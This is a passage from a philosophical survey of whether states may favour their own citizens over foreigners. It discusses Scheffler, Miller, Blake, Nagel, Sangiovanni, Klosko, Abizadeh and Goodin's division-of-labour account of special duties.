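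This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a right to act on a tie directly from its value. It is less of a problem for Scheffler because, according to Abizadeh and Gilabert, he holds only that valuable relationships give us "presumptively decisive reasons", which other moral considerations can outweigh. Abizadeh and Gilabert go further and hold that recognizing the value of relationships gives us general duties as well as special ones. If it matters so much that people have families and communities, we have some reason to help strangers have them too.

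### Nobody chose the tie

Immigrants who become citizens choose their new country, but most people are born into theirs. Critics who believe that people acquire special responsibilities only through their own voluntary acts therefore deny that membership by itself creates such responsibilities. *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (Scheffler 1995) calls this the voluntarist objection. The critics do not always require a promise. Joining a group or willingly accepting its benefits might be enough. But they think it unreasonable to burden someone because of a relationship she did nothing to enter.

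Nationalists tend to take the opposite view. McMahan notes that they often expect more loyalty from people born into the nation than from those who join it later, sometimes even after those born into it have left. He quotes an Agatha Christie novel in which the heroine refuses to pity a captured Nazi spy, a naturalized German who was born English, because "it wasn't her country she was working for". Hardly anyone would go that far, and nobody calls Einstein a traitor for helping the United States against Germany.

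The usual reply to voluntarists is that their principle would rule out too much. A girl doesn't choose her parents or her brother, and she can't stop being her brother's sister, yet these relationships are among the clearest sources of duties. A voluntarist could say that she accepted the benefits of family life, but a two-year-old can't decline them. This argument is no more convincing for nations, because a child can't decline her first language either.

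This reply shows that unchosen ties can create duties, but not that nationality is such a tie. McMahan thinks that, outside the family, a tie is a better basis for partiality the more freely people have entered it, and he is uneasy about letting blood and birth settle our deepest public loyalties. On the other side, he reports Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz's suggestion that people feel more secure in an identity they don't have to earn, since they can't lose it by failing. That is a reason for a nation to accept its members unconditionally, but not obviously a reason for them to owe it more.

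In the related debate about political obligation, Fossen (2025), in *Membership, Political Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, criticizes the claim that belonging to a political community grounds people's obligations to it, by examining the role such theories give membership in a person's judgment about what to do. A duty to support one's political community differs from a duty to help fellow members, but anyone who derives both from membership alone has to answer the same criticism.

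Critics call nationality "morally arbitrary" because people don't choose it. Miller answers that an unchosen feature can still be relevant, as when we rightly treat people born with disabilities differently because of their needs. Knight (2011), in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, replies that the critics should object to unequal advantage, not to different treatment. Giving a disabled child more resources reduces unequal advantage, whereas giving a rich country's children more because of their nationality usually increases it. Knight thinks it is wrong to disadvantage people for their race or sex because they are not responsible for them. If so, it is equally wrong to disadvantage people for their nationality.

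Knight's reply about need is convincing, but his explanation of what is wrong with racial disadvantage, which he admits is the most controversial part of his argument, is less convincing. Suppose a harmless pill allowed anyone to change their skin color. Black people who declined to take it would then be responsible, in a sense, for remaining black, but paying them less would be just as wrong. If lack of choice is not the whole explanation of why racism is wrong, then the fact that people don't choose their nationality is not enough to put it in the same category as race.

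### Those who already have more

The other objection in Scheffler's lecture is on behalf of outsiders. He imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no special ties and owe each other the same. A and B then join a group that C does not belong to, and so acquire associative duties to each other. Each must now often put the other's interests ahead of C's. C's claims on A and B are now weaker than their claims on each other, and also weaker than their claims on him, since he has no associates of his own to put first.

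Suppose A and B belong to a group and C does not. If A and B find their membership rewarding, they already have something that C lacks, and a duty to look after each other gives them a further advantage. C has done nothing to deserve being worse off. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. It is stronger if A and B are also rich and C is poor. C would then gain little by forming a group with D, who is just as poor, because each would have a strong claim on someone with very little to give. Similarly, a Norwegian and a Malawian may have equally strong claims on their own compatriots, but the Norwegian's claim is worth far more.

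Scheffler thinks one reply to the objection fails. The reply is that rewarding relationships are impossible unless people commit themselves to putting each other first, and that morality must leave room for such an important part of life. This explains why A and B want to make the commitment, but not why C should bear the burden. It also makes the duties depend on commitment, so a father who never committed himself to his child would have no special duties to that child.

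A better answer is that A's duties to B are additional to what A owes C. Seglow finds this view in the work of Thomas Pogge and Diane Jeske. Suppose A would have owed C a day's help each month if A had never met B. A still owes C the full day, and whatever A owes B comes out of the rest of A's time. Scheffler replies that B still ends up with a greater claim on A than C has, which was the objectors' complaint. But as Seglow says, it is hard to see how A wrongs C if C receives everything he would have been entitled to anyway.

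The usefulness of this answer, like that of Barry and Tan's view, depends on whether global justice requires equality or only that everyone have enough. Seglow notes that poor countries mostly grow rich through means other than transfers, such as fairer trade and better government, so a rich country could help them considerably without making deep cuts to its own hospitals. But reforming trade and canceling debts still take money and political effort, and governments have limited amounts of both.

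Knight points out, awkwardly for Miller, that purely additional duties to compatriots do not conflict with even a demanding theory of global justice. If Miller wants these duties to defeat such a theory, they must sometimes reduce what outsiders would otherwise receive, and then he can't use the additional-duties answer to the distributive objection. The health ministry, for example, has money for one program. If the five people abroad were already entitled to that money, the citizen's claim is not an addition to theirs. If they weren't, spending it on him is not unfair, but we can't say so until we know what they are entitled to.

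Seglow responds to the objection by denying that compatriots have a basic duty to rank one another above foreigners. Their duty is to maintain a civic community, for example by paying for schools and taking part in politics, and citizens of poor countries have the same duty. He concedes that in a very unequal world the effect is much the same as if rich people did put each other first. But he thinks a genuine duty can be outweighed, and he expects duties of global justice to override duties to compatriots for some time to come. This seems the most defensible position for someone who takes the objection seriously, though it preserves the tie between compatriots only by giving up much of the priority that states now give their citizens.

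### Citizens who do not identify with the nation

Even if nations do create special duties, a government has to deal with all its citizens, and some of them don't think of themselves as members of the nation. An immigrant may have been a citizen for twenty years without ever feeling that the country's holidays, architecture and figures of speech, all shaped by her neighbors' religion, were hers. Miller acknowledges in the encyclopedia that people in this position may see themselves as second-class citizens, and that the majority may see them that way too, even when the law treats everyone alike.

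Some critics would solve the problem by basing national identity only on political principles that anyone can accept. Miller replies, following the political theorist Bernard Yack, that no such nation exists, and that if one did, its members would have no reason to object to being absorbed by a larger state with the same principles. Miller would prefer to change national identity through democratic debate, for instance by giving minority faiths a part in a coronation. That may work over time, but it could take too long to help the immigrant, who may need a kidney this year.

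If the duty to help fellow citizens depended on mutual commitment, people would owe less to a compatriot who did not feel committed to them, and a hospital would have grounds for moving her down the waiting list. Nobody should defend that conclusion. Scheffler's theory looks more helpful, because it requires only that she have good reason to value the tie. But she may not have such a reason if the majority has always treated her as an outsider, and her claim would then be weakest where her compatriots had treated her worst.

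Miller can appeal to the reciprocity he recognizes among citizens. If a citizen has paid her taxes and obeyed the law for twenty years, the hospital owes her the same care as anyone else who has done so. That verdict is surely right, but it rests on her citizenship and would hold even if the country contained no nation.

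## Could shared state institutions justify the priority instead?

The immigrant who needs a kidney has lived for twenty years under the same laws, courts and taxes as her neighbors. Several philosophers think people owe more to their compatriots because they share institutions like these, whether or not they share a history or an identity. Most of these philosophers work in the tradition of John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed principles for a society's main political and economic institutions. His difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the people who have least. Rawls applied this principle within each state and proposed nothing like it between states.

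Early critics asked why Rawls applied the difference principle only within a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) describes how Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that world trade had become a scheme of cooperation too, so the principle should apply to everyone. Brian Barry answered that trade alone does not create the right kind of tie. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, and nobody thinks this made the Beaker Folk and their trading partners a single cooperative enterprise. Anyone who wants to confine equality to the state therefore has to find a tie between fellow citizens that trading partners lack.

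### Coercion

Michael Blake, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), finds a justification for the priority in the state's use of force. He starts from the value of autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life to some degree. Someone who coerces her puts his will in place of hers, so he must either stop or give her a justification that respects her autonomy. A state coerces everyone who lives under its laws by threatening them with fines and prison. It can't stop, because people would have even less control over their lives without courts and police. So it must justify its laws to everyone who lives under them, including those who do worst.

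Blake thinks this justification must include a concern for equality. Laws of property, contract and taxation strongly affect who ends up rich, and a government could write them in many ways. A badly paid cleaner can ask why the state makes her obey these rules when different rules would have left her better off. Blake thinks the state can justify them to her only if no alternative would have done more for the people with the least, a condition known as the difference principle.

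Foreigners living abroad do not earn and own things under the state's laws, so Blake thinks the state need not justify their relative shares to them. He thinks it should still be concerned about absolute deprivation, such as a family's lack of clean water, which is a deprivation however the neighbors live. A family in a small flat among villas may be deprived only in comparison with its neighbors. Blake bases the extra duty at home on an impartial principle that demands more among people who share coercive institutions, because those institutions need their own justification. He denies that the duty comes from caring more about one's countrymen.

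George Klosko (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, doubts that coercion leads to equality in this way. Even the poorest citizen has excellent reason to accept laws that protect her from murder, and nobody needs to raise her income to win her agreement. Klosko complains that distributive justice functions "almost as a bribe" in Blake's argument. The complaint is more convincing about criminal law than about property law. The cleaner has reason to want some law of property, but that doesn't explain why she should accept the one she lives under. Even so, Blake has to assume that she may hold out for the best terms available to people in her position, and a surgeon who would earn more under different rules might want to hold out too.

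### Acting in the members' name

Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), adds that a state claims to act on behalf of the people it coerces, most of whom never chose to join it. They have to obey its laws, and he also calls them those laws' "putative joint authors." Nagel thinks a state that involves people's wills in this way owes them an explanation of any inequality that comes from luck, such as having rich parents.

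It is not obvious why authorship should matter so much. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, reconstructs the reasoning, which starts from the assumption that an inequality is unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Millions of people buying groceries, hiring staff and changing jobs may together leave some families very poor, although no individual has done anything wrong or is responsible for the overall result. But a group with central procedures for making and enforcing decisions may be responsible as a group, because its decisions can differ from those of its members.

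Miklosi takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Suppose a committee of three will build a clinic if it is both needed and affordable. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is needed but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unnecessary. A majority believes the clinic is needed and a majority believes it is affordable, yet a majority opposes building it. To be consistent, the committee must do more than count votes on each question, and it will sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. On this account, a state is a group agent of the same kind, but the participants in world trade do not form one.

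Nagel's conclusion about foreigners is harsher than Blake's. He thinks states owe outsiders humanitarian help against starvation and violence, but no duties of justice exist beyond the state. Miklosi argues that this conclusion is wrong even if groups can be responsible in the way Pettit describes. He denies that injustice always requires a responsible agent, and argues that Nagel's own link between authority and justice should lead us to judge the system of states as a whole.

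Critics also worry that a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by dropping any pretense of acting for his subjects. Nagel replies that even colonial rulers acted in their subjects' name in a broad sense, since they expected the colonized to uphold the law and professed to serve the colonized people's interests. This reply deals with colonialism, but it stretches "in their name" to include almost anyone who lives under a legal system.

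### Reciprocity and public goods

If a country's police and prisons disappeared overnight but people kept paying taxes and respecting each other's property, it is hard to believe that the poor would lose their claim to a fair share. Andrea Sangiovanni, in *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), bases equality on reciprocity, which would survive the change. A software engineer can sell her skills only because other people obey the law and pay for the courts that enforce her contracts. She owes them a fair return for sustaining the state that makes her career possible, and Sangiovanni thinks a fair return is an egalitarian one.

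According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sangiovanni would accept that global institutions can create similar duties, but only regarding the goods they produce. Large inequalities between countries could therefore remain. Heaney's *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (2016) accepts the principle of reciprocity for the sake of argument but denies that, given the facts, it limits egalitarian duties to the state.

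Klosko also starts from cooperation, but he concentrates on public goods that people need for an acceptable life, such as law and order, defense and basic public health. A country can't defend some residents without defending their neighbors, and it can defend them only if most people pay and obey. The state therefore compels everyone to contribute. Klosko thinks everyone it compels should have an equal say in how it provides these goods. People will disagree about whether to have a draft or a volunteer army, for example, and they need a fair way to decide.

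A vote is worth little to someone who works sixteen hours a day or cannot read. Klosko therefore concludes that the state must ensure everyone has enough education, income and leisure to take part in politics. This conclusion connects coercion to redistribution, a step he finds missing in Blake and Nagel, but it does not require equal incomes. For instance, limits on campaign spending could keep rich people from buying influence without redistributing their wealth.

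Another of Klosko's arguments could require more. If people must share the burdens of a cooperative scheme, he argues, the state must distribute the scheme's benefits fairly, by a standard those people choose through fair procedures. The benefits include much of the business that courts and roads make possible, but he denies that they include everything anyone earns. Like the duty of fair play that McMahan finds among compatriots, these duties hold only among people who contribute. Klosko admits that they will not cover a few people, who may need the protection of another principle. Anyone who treats society as a club for mutual benefit faces the same difficulty.

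The boundaries of cooperation can also change. Klosko says that if NATO, the Western military alliance, were essential to its members' security, their citizens would have extra duties to one another. He says a threat such as global warming could create duties to redistribute across borders if people everywhere had to cut their energy use to survive it. In 2009, he thought no such threat was severe enough yet. Someone who believes climate change is now that severe could accept his premises and reach a much more international conclusion.

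### Equality and urgent need

These theories explain why Luxembourg should address the gap between its bankers and its cleaners even if the cleaners lack nothing essential. Klosko reports that national income per person in 2006 was more than $76,000 in Luxembourg and $250 in Rwanda. On Blake's view, the problem is that so many Rwandans were destitute, and the gap between the two countries is not unjust in itself. In the figures Klosko cites, about 60 percent of Rwandans lived on less than a dollar a day.

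None of this shows that a citizen's urgent need outranks a foreigner's. The health ministry's patient and the five people abroad are all in absolute need, and a concern for autonomy gives the ministry no reason to prefer the citizen. The ministry must treat its citizens as equals, so it must not favor a rich patient over a poor one who is just as ill. But a government that took Blake's reasons seriously might have to postpone some redistribution among its well-fed citizens until foreigners had enough to live on.

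A defender of the ministry might say that the citizen has a claim of justice while the five have only a claim to charity. Klosko notes that many scholars divide our duties this way, and he thinks that if they are right, rich countries' present spending is largely justified. But a claim of justice does not always seem to outweigh a claim to charity. A landlord who owes his tenant a fifty-dollar refund has a duty of justice to pay it, but he should use the money to save a stranger's life if he cannot do both. Klosko sets out only to show that duties to compatriots exist, and he treats weighing them against duties to the global poor as a separate task.

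The citizen would have a better case if he had paid for years into a health service that promised him this treatment, because the ministry would then be withholding something he had paid for. That might well put him ahead of the five, but a private insurer that had taken his premiums would owe him the same. If the ministry is deciding whether to start a new program, it has not yet promised him the treatment.

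### Coercion at the border

States also use force against foreigners, most obviously to keep them out. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh argues that democrats must justify coercive laws to everyone subject to them, and that border laws coerce foreigners as well as citizens. He concludes that foreigners have a right to take part in deciding how a state controls its borders, or at least in deciding whether its citizens may control them alone. He would give a greater say to foreigners who can't have an adequate range of options without entry.

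Abizadeh distinguishes being subject to coercion from being successfully coerced. American law threatens force against a Zambian who has never thought of emigrating, just as it does against a Mexican whom guards turn back. He compares the Zambian to a contented slave, who is subject to coercion even though she wants to stay, because her master would punish her if she tried to leave.

Abizadeh's conclusion concerns a democratic say and does not give foreigners a right to equal shares. But he takes the demand for justification from Blake, who must explain why only a state's coercion at home calls for concern with relative shares. Blake answers that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. A state that turns someone away at an airport must justify keeping her out, while it must justify to its own people the whole system of law under which they earn and own things.

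That is a reasonable distinction, although immigration law also affects what people earn. A bricklayer may want to emigrate because wages are higher abroad, and some citizens there may want to exclude him because they fear he will lower those wages. Perhaps the state owes him a work permit, or better options where he lives, instead of a share of its tax revenue. Blake can accept that, but he can't say the state owes the bricklayer no justification.

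David Miller objected that merely stopping someone from doing something need not invade her autonomy. In his example, Jane tells Peter that she won't go with him to a particular Thai restaurant, and Peter remains free to eat elsewhere. Abizadeh (2010) replies in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* with a case in which Jane threatens to kill Peter if he goes there. Peter can still eat elsewhere, but she has plainly coerced him. Abizadeh adds that laws against murder and trespass also only forbid actions, so Miller would have to exempt much of the law from democratic justification.

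Abizadeh seems to have the stronger argument here. Miller also accepts that a prohibition invades autonomy if it leaves someone without adequate options. A sick woman may well be in that position if no hospital in her own country can treat her and neighboring countries' border guards keep her from reaching one that can.

Michael Rabinder James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, proposes a narrower principle, that coercion requires democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. This principle covers citizens, who can't easily escape their state's laws. It less clearly excludes foreigners. The Zambian did not choose to be subject to American border law, and she will remain subject to it as long as it forbids her to enter.

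Other critics look beyond borders to the world economy. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that countries have no real option of leaving the World Trade Organization because they would lose access to global markets. Laura Valentini's *Coercion and (global) justice* (2011) distinguishes interactional coercion, which calls for rules about when states may interfere with one another, from systemic coercion. She thinks justifying systemic coercion requires global principles of socioeconomic justice.

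The encyclopedia answers that if the World Trade Organization forces harmful policies on poor countries, it should stop, and we don't need a principle of global equality to see why. This works for particular abuses, but if countries can't do without some system of trade rules, ending the rules altogether isn't an option. Blake argued similarly that because people can't do without the state, it must be justified to those who do worst under it.

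### Residents who are not citizens

A Turkish welder who has worked in Germany for thirty years without becoming a citizen lives under German law and pays German taxes. On Blake's, Sangiovanni's and Klosko's theories, he seems to have the same claim to a fair share as any German. Klosko says that people owe these duties to one another as participants in a cooperative scheme, not as fellow citizens, and his principle of equal participation implies that the welder should be able to vote. A German who moved to Australia at twenty and pays nothing to Germany has a much weaker claim on Germany. These theories therefore support partiality toward residents, which overlaps with partiality toward compatriots but sometimes conflicts with it.

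The welder poses a harder problem for Nagel. If Germany does not act in his name, it could tax him for thirty years without owing him justice. If it does, a state can act in someone's name without making him a citizen or giving him a vote. Nagel's broad reading of colonial rule suggests he would have to say that Germany does act in the welder's name.

A tourist also has to obey German law and pay tax on his meals, but nobody thinks Germany owes him an equal share of its wealth. This is partly because he will leave in two weeks and the law has little effect on his prospects, whereas it has shaped most of the welder's adult life.

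More troubling, a rich state can avoid acquiring duties of equality by refusing to admit poor people. Defenders could answer that nobody has to enter every relationship that would create duties, just as a man who never has children isn't evading the duties of a father. But unlike him, states use force to avoid the relationship, by keeping out people who would otherwise become residents.

### A universal principle and agent-relative reasons

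Blake's principle applies to every state, since each must justify itself to whomever it coerces, but the reasons it gives states are agent-relative. Germany, but not Denmark, must justify German law to the welder. Germany also may not treat its own residents unfairly to persuade two other governments to treat theirs fairly. It might have to if its reason were an agent-neutral one to reduce unfairness everywhere. Reciprocity is similar in that everyone should make a fair return for what they receive, but each person owes it to those who helped provide it.

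Miller thinks the tie between compatriots is itself a reason, whereas on this view the tie matters because of a universal principle. The priority is therefore derived, but unlike Goodin's, it doesn't depend on efficiency. Even if Denmark could look after Germany's residents better, Germany would still have to justify any laws it kept enforcing against them. Germany's duty, like the one in Goodin's lease example, comes from a general rule and a particular relationship. A landlord can't set his tenant's claim aside merely because he would like to house someone needier, though a sufficiently urgent need might override it.

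## Could favoring compatriots be a division of labor among states?

Unlike Blake, Goodin argues that a government's special responsibility for its citizens depends on how well the division of the world into states works for people everywhere. He reached this view by first collecting legal rules about how states may treat citizens and foreigners, and then arguing that the usual explanations of special duties don't fit these rules.

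### What states may do only to their own citizens

Philosophers who discuss special duties usually assume that these duties call for especially good treatment. To check this against people's settled moral convictions, Goodin used the law as a rough guide to them. He looked to domestic public law for the treatment of citizens and international law for the treatment of foreigners. In both cases he relied on customary law because it grows out of long practice and reflects the judgment of a great many people, whereas a few people can write a statute or a treaty at short notice.

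Some of his examples concern what a state may take from people. If the British government needs a merchant ship to supply troops in the South Atlantic, it may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters and compensate the owner, but it may not requisition a Dutch ship, even in British waters, except in an extreme emergency. A state may draft its citizens when they live abroad, but international law has long exempted foreigners from military service even in the country where they live. A state may also tax citizens who have moved abroad, but it may not tax foreigners abroad on what they earn there.

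These rules have mostly survived, though practice varies. Goodin noted that the United States drafted permanent residents who were not citizens. It ended the draft in 1973, but most immigrant men between 18 and 25 must still register in case it returns. The United States is also one of the very few countries that make much use of the power to tax citizens living abroad. Most others tax only their residents.

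Goodin's other examples concern harm. A state may not dam a river that crosses the border, or let factory fumes drift over the border and injure foreigners, though it may let the fumes injure its own citizens. It also may not apply to foreigners the limits it sets on the damages its citizens can recover. American law capped the liability of nuclear operators, at $560 million by Goodin's figure. Goodin thought that if an accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit had contaminated both sides of the Canadian border, the cap would have bound the American victims but not the Canadian ones.

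The law has changed more in these areas. Congress raised the cap later in 1988, and it is now above $10 billion. Both countries have also joined a treaty that sends all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happens, so the cap would probably apply to Canadians today. A United Nations convention on shared rivers, in force since 2014, entitles each member state along a river to an equitable share of its use and requires it to take appropriate steps to prevent significant harm to the others. That is less strict than a ban on diverting water to their disadvantage. Citizens have also gained some protection from their own governments. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated the rights of a woman who lived beside a plant treating tannery waste.

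Goodin's last example is more general. Relying on the 1955 edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard handbook, he says that a state may treat its citizens more or less as it likes but must treat foreigners on its territory by ordinary standards of civilization. It can't excuse a failure to do so by pointing out that it protects its own people no better. This contrast was already partly out of date in 1988, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, requires its member states to respect their own citizens' rights as well.

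Goodin acknowledges that states often treat their citizens better than foreigners. A state has a legal duty to protect its citizens when they are attacked abroad and to see that they have basic necessities, but it has no such duty toward foreigners in other countries unless it has signed a treaty. American states have at various times barred even resident foreigners from working as dentists, teachers, peddlers and pool hall operators, and some have stopped them from owning land. Goodin claims only that the situation is much more mixed than philosophers had supposed, and takes no position on which pattern is more common.

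The legal changes since then weaken his examples about harm but leave the ones about property, labor and money largely intact. The rules may still be weak evidence about morality. Governments made them, and may forbid sending fumes across a border more out of respect for one another's territory than out of concern for the people who breathe the fumes. But Goodin needs only the modest claim that compatriots sometimes have less protection than strangers, which taxes and conscription are enough to support.

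### Magnifying and multiplying duties

On one common view, special relationships strengthen our existing duties. Letting anyone starve is wrong, but letting one's sister or compatriot starve is worse. Goodin calls this the magnifier model. It fits the rules about help fairly well, since a state must do more for a citizen in trouble than for a foreigner. But a relationship that magnifies duties ought to magnify all of them. If a state's duty to feed its citizens is stronger than its duty to feed foreigners, its duty not to poison its citizens' air should be stronger too, but in Goodin's examples it is weaker.

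On the multiplier model, relationships also create new duties, as Goodin's lease did. This explains still more of the help that compatriots owe one another, but not why they may burden one another more. Contracts, the clearest case of new duties, can protect people from harm as well as secure them help. A coal merchant who was free to stop supplying a bakery may lose that freedom when he signs a contract, which makes the baker safer. We would expect fellow citizenship to add protections in the same way. Instead it seems to remove some, and it is hard to see why anyone would welcome a relationship that exposed them to harms from which strangers are safe.

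Goodin answers that most relationships bind both sides. If Anna's compatriots must pay for her treatment when she falls ill, she must also pay for theirs, and the state may tax her for that purpose. What looks like a weaker duty not to harm Anna is then a condition of the stronger duty to help her. She can accept the burdens because she can't have the help without them, and she gains more from the help than she loses through the burdens.

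This accounts well for taxes, conscription and the requisitioned ship, but it is less convincing about fumes and rivers. Goodin allows that one could perhaps tell a long enough story to persuade us that everyone eventually gains from letting factories pollute, and that the benefits fairly compensate people downwind for the harm. That would be very hard to show for a family whose child has asthma.

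### The state as a mutual-benefit society

Goodin thinks that anyone who gives this answer is treating the state as a mutual-benefit society, whatever model they started with. Such a society may impose hardship on its members as long as some good comes of it. It may not impose hardship on outsiders, who are not party to the arrangement, but it also owes them no share of what its members produce. This matches the conventional view of international relations, on which a state's main duty to foreigners is to leave them as it found them.

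If people have special duties to those whose cooperation benefits them, membership should go to whoever contributes. States use citizenship instead, and citizens and contributors are often different people. Guest workers may add more to an economy over many years than they take out, yet many countries deny them much of what citizens receive. Goodin compares this to a workers' cooperative that needs more labor and hires employees instead of selling them shares. If the existing members justify their own share by saying that the benefits belong to the people who produce them, they can't consistently leave the employees out.

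People with severe disabilities from birth raise the opposite problem. Some will always cost the state more than they contribute, and a society that existed only for mutual benefit would have to exclude them, though their parents could choose to support them from their own earnings. The society could not include them through insurance either, because people insure against risks they still face, and those born healthy know they have escaped this one. Yet states do not expel such citizens, and nearly everyone is glad that they don't.

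Membership can't really be about contribution, even if citizenship is defended as a convenient, approximate way of identifying contributors. Goodin accepts that a society might reasonably tolerate rough boundaries, since nobody can calculate each person's net contribution every year, and a man who draws benefits today may pay taxes for the next thirty years. But correcting the two errors he describes would take little effort, because guest workers and people with lifelong disabilities are easy to identify. States correct neither, and most people would be horrified if they corrected the second.

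This is a good argument against anyone who bases the duties of compatriots on strict reciprocity. It is less clear that everyone who believes in special relationships has to do so. Parents may make their teenage son spend a Saturday painting the fence, but not the boy next door. They also do much more for their son than for the neighbor's, and they would do just as much for a severely disabled daughter who could never paint anything. A family thus combines heavier burdens with more generous help, and it does not expel members who fail to contribute. Miller, who puts nations in the same class as families, can say that nations combine the two in a similar way. Goodin would then need a separate argument, such as those Brighouse and Swift give, that nations are not enough like families.

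### Assigned responsibility

Goodin proposes that states are assigned their special duties, as a lifeguard is. Not every general duty needs assigning. If you are alone on the beach when a swimmer gets into trouble, the rescue is your job because you are the only one there. On a crowded beach, where nobody is closer or clearly a better swimmer than the rest, the rescue is no particular person's job until people appoint someone.

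Lifeguards are chosen for being strong swimmers, but an Olympic swimmer who happens to be sunbathing nearby does not share the lifeguard's special responsibility. Nor can the lifeguard excuse herself from a rescue because another applicant would have done the job as well. Even if the choice between them was arbitrary, somebody had to have the job, and everyone on the beach now leaves rescues to her. Similarly, it makes no moral difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, but once it has settled on the left, drivers have a good reason to keep to that side.

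Goodin therefore says that special duties get all their moral force from general duties, although we can't always deduce from the general duties who should do what. A further rule, which may be largely arbitrary, has to settle that. For states, the assignment has mostly come about through historical accident and convention. It must determine who is responsible for a person and what they must do. A parent's duty to give a child a healthy diet, for example, clearly falls on the parent but only vaguely specifies which foods to provide.

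Assigning responsibility usually works better than sharing it equally, as in a hospital. If every doctor in a hospital with a hundred patients gave each of them a hundredth of her time, the patients would do much worse than if each had his own doctor, even if some doctors are better than others. One reason is specialization. Another is that a doctor has to know a good deal about a patient before she can help him at all, and nobody can absorb a hundred complicated histories at once.

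Some tasks also require each person to have an advocate. A trial under the adversarial system works only if somebody is on the defendant's side, and a different lawyer at each hearing would serve him badly. Goodin thinks children may need a particular champion for psychological reasons. Similarly, under traditional international law, a foreigner generally can't bring a claim directly against a state that mistreats her, and her own government takes up the case for her.

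These reasons apply easily to a health ministry. It knows which diseases are common in its country, where the hospitals are, and roughly how many people it has to plan for. If two hundred governments each ran a two-hundredth of every hospital in the world, sick people everywhere would suffer.

Goodin gives shared nationality some role in deciding who is responsible for whom. People may be easier to govern together if they speak the same language, and they may want to live with others like themselves. These are reasons to draw a border in one place rather than another. If members of a group enjoy helping one another, they will do it well, which is a reason to make them responsible for one another. But their shared traits, like the lifeguard's strong stroke, only help explain the assignment and are not the source of the duty.

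The model also explains the legal examples reasonably well. A surgeon may cut open her own patient because she is responsible for his overall welfare, but a passing colleague may not. Similarly, a government responsible for its citizens may impose sacrifices on them as part of schemes that benefit them all, but other governments may not. The comparison has limits, because a government that permits a polluting factory harms some citizens for the sake of others, which a surgeon may not do to her patients. Goodin says little about how a state should divide such sacrifices fairly. His account better explains the protection that states owe foreigners on their territory, which he suggests is what remains of everyone's general duty after states have divided up most of the work.

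### Changing the assignment

On Goodin's account, responsibilities can exist because they are useful without people having to set them aside whenever doing so would be more useful. He separates the question of whether to interfere in the middle of a rescue from the question of whether the lifeguard should keep her job, which whoever appoints lifeguards can take up later. He compares this to indirect consequentialism, which judges rules or roles by their results and then tells people to follow the rules without calculating the results of each act.

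This division of labor makes the health ministry's position more stable than it would be if officials did the most good they could with every budget. If a minister thinks Danish hospitals would treat her citizens better than her own do, she can propose a treaty with Denmark, but she has to keep her own hospitals open in the meantime. She also may not close a cancer ward merely because she has worked out that the money would save more people in a neighboring country whose government competently looks after them.

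A town council can dismiss a lifeguard, but it is less clear where anyone can reconsider the assignment of people to states. Goodin mentions one body that has assigned peoples to states, the United Nations Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories on their way to self-government. It suspended its work in 1994 after Palau, the last of these territories, became independent. Borders still change through treaties, secession and war, but no forum regularly reviews whether the present assignment serves people well. Telling officials to leave the question to another forum may therefore amount to telling them to drop it.

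Goodin argues that a general duty can override a special duty that derives from it, at least in exceptional circumstances. He says that the assignment of responsibilities among states never works perfectly and that the present one is very imperfect. He concludes that it is now "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to put compatriots first.

This conclusion is surprising, since the argument began by explaining why states should look after their own citizens, and the word "ordinarily" is stronger than the argument supports. Goodin shows that the priority should give way where the system of states fails. How often it should give way depends on how many people lack a government able to protect them and on whether outsiders could help without making things worse, and he offers no figures on either. A reader could accept his theory and still think that most of what most governments do for their own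 citizens is justified.

### Paley and Shue

The idea that people do more good by looking after those closest to them is much older than Goodin's article. William Paley, an English clergyman and early utilitarian, made a well-known statement of it in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). McMahan quotes Paley's claim that the world is happier when each man attends to his own affairs and family than when he leaves them to manage his neighbor's "with less knowledge, conveniency, and success." Paley was warning against what he called an excess of mistaken generosity, while Goodin uses similar reasoning to argue that rich countries are not generous enough.

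Goodin saw the eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian Wolff as a predecessor. Wolff held that each nation should care for itself, but he derived this duty from a scheme for the common good of all nations. Goodin later reprinted his article in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, a collection of his essays, but one need not be a utilitarian to accept the argument. It requires only that everyone has some general duties to help other people and that these are easier to carry out when people divide the work, and a Kantian can agree with both claims.

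In the same issue of *Ethics*, Henry Shue made a related argument about human rights in *Mediating Duties* (1988). He observed that although every child has a right to food, it doesn't follow that every adult has a duty to feed every child, which hardly anyone could afford to do. Negative duties can be universal because everyone can refrain from harming everyone else, but people have to divide up positive duties somehow. Even securing a right not to be assaulted costs money, since someone has to pay the police.

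Shue was much less willing than Goodin to rely on existing borders. It once made sense to help only those nearby, because people could do little for anyone far away, but technology has removed that reason. But he also thought it would be hopeless to make each person responsible for foreigners as such, because there are billions of them and one person's duties can't keep growing with the world's population. He therefore looked to institutions, which can coordinate many small contributions. He hoped international organizations, and even multinational companies, would redirect some of their resources toward securing people's rights. He thought philosophers first had to find a non-arbitrary way to assign the underlying duties to individuals without "a hopeless quest for prior connections" between helpers and the people they help.

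Goodin cited Shue's article as support and said that nationality is just the kind of institution Shue had in mind. But they differ over how much arbitrariness to accept in assigning duties. Goodin thinks an assignment that began as a historical accident can still bind, as long as it gives everyone a capable protector. Shue thinks someone who bears the burden of another person's rights can reasonably ask why it falls on her. A lifeguard who applied for the job and draws a salary can fairly be told that somebody had to do it, but that answer may not satisfy a taxpayer in a poor country whose neighbors happen to be very ill.

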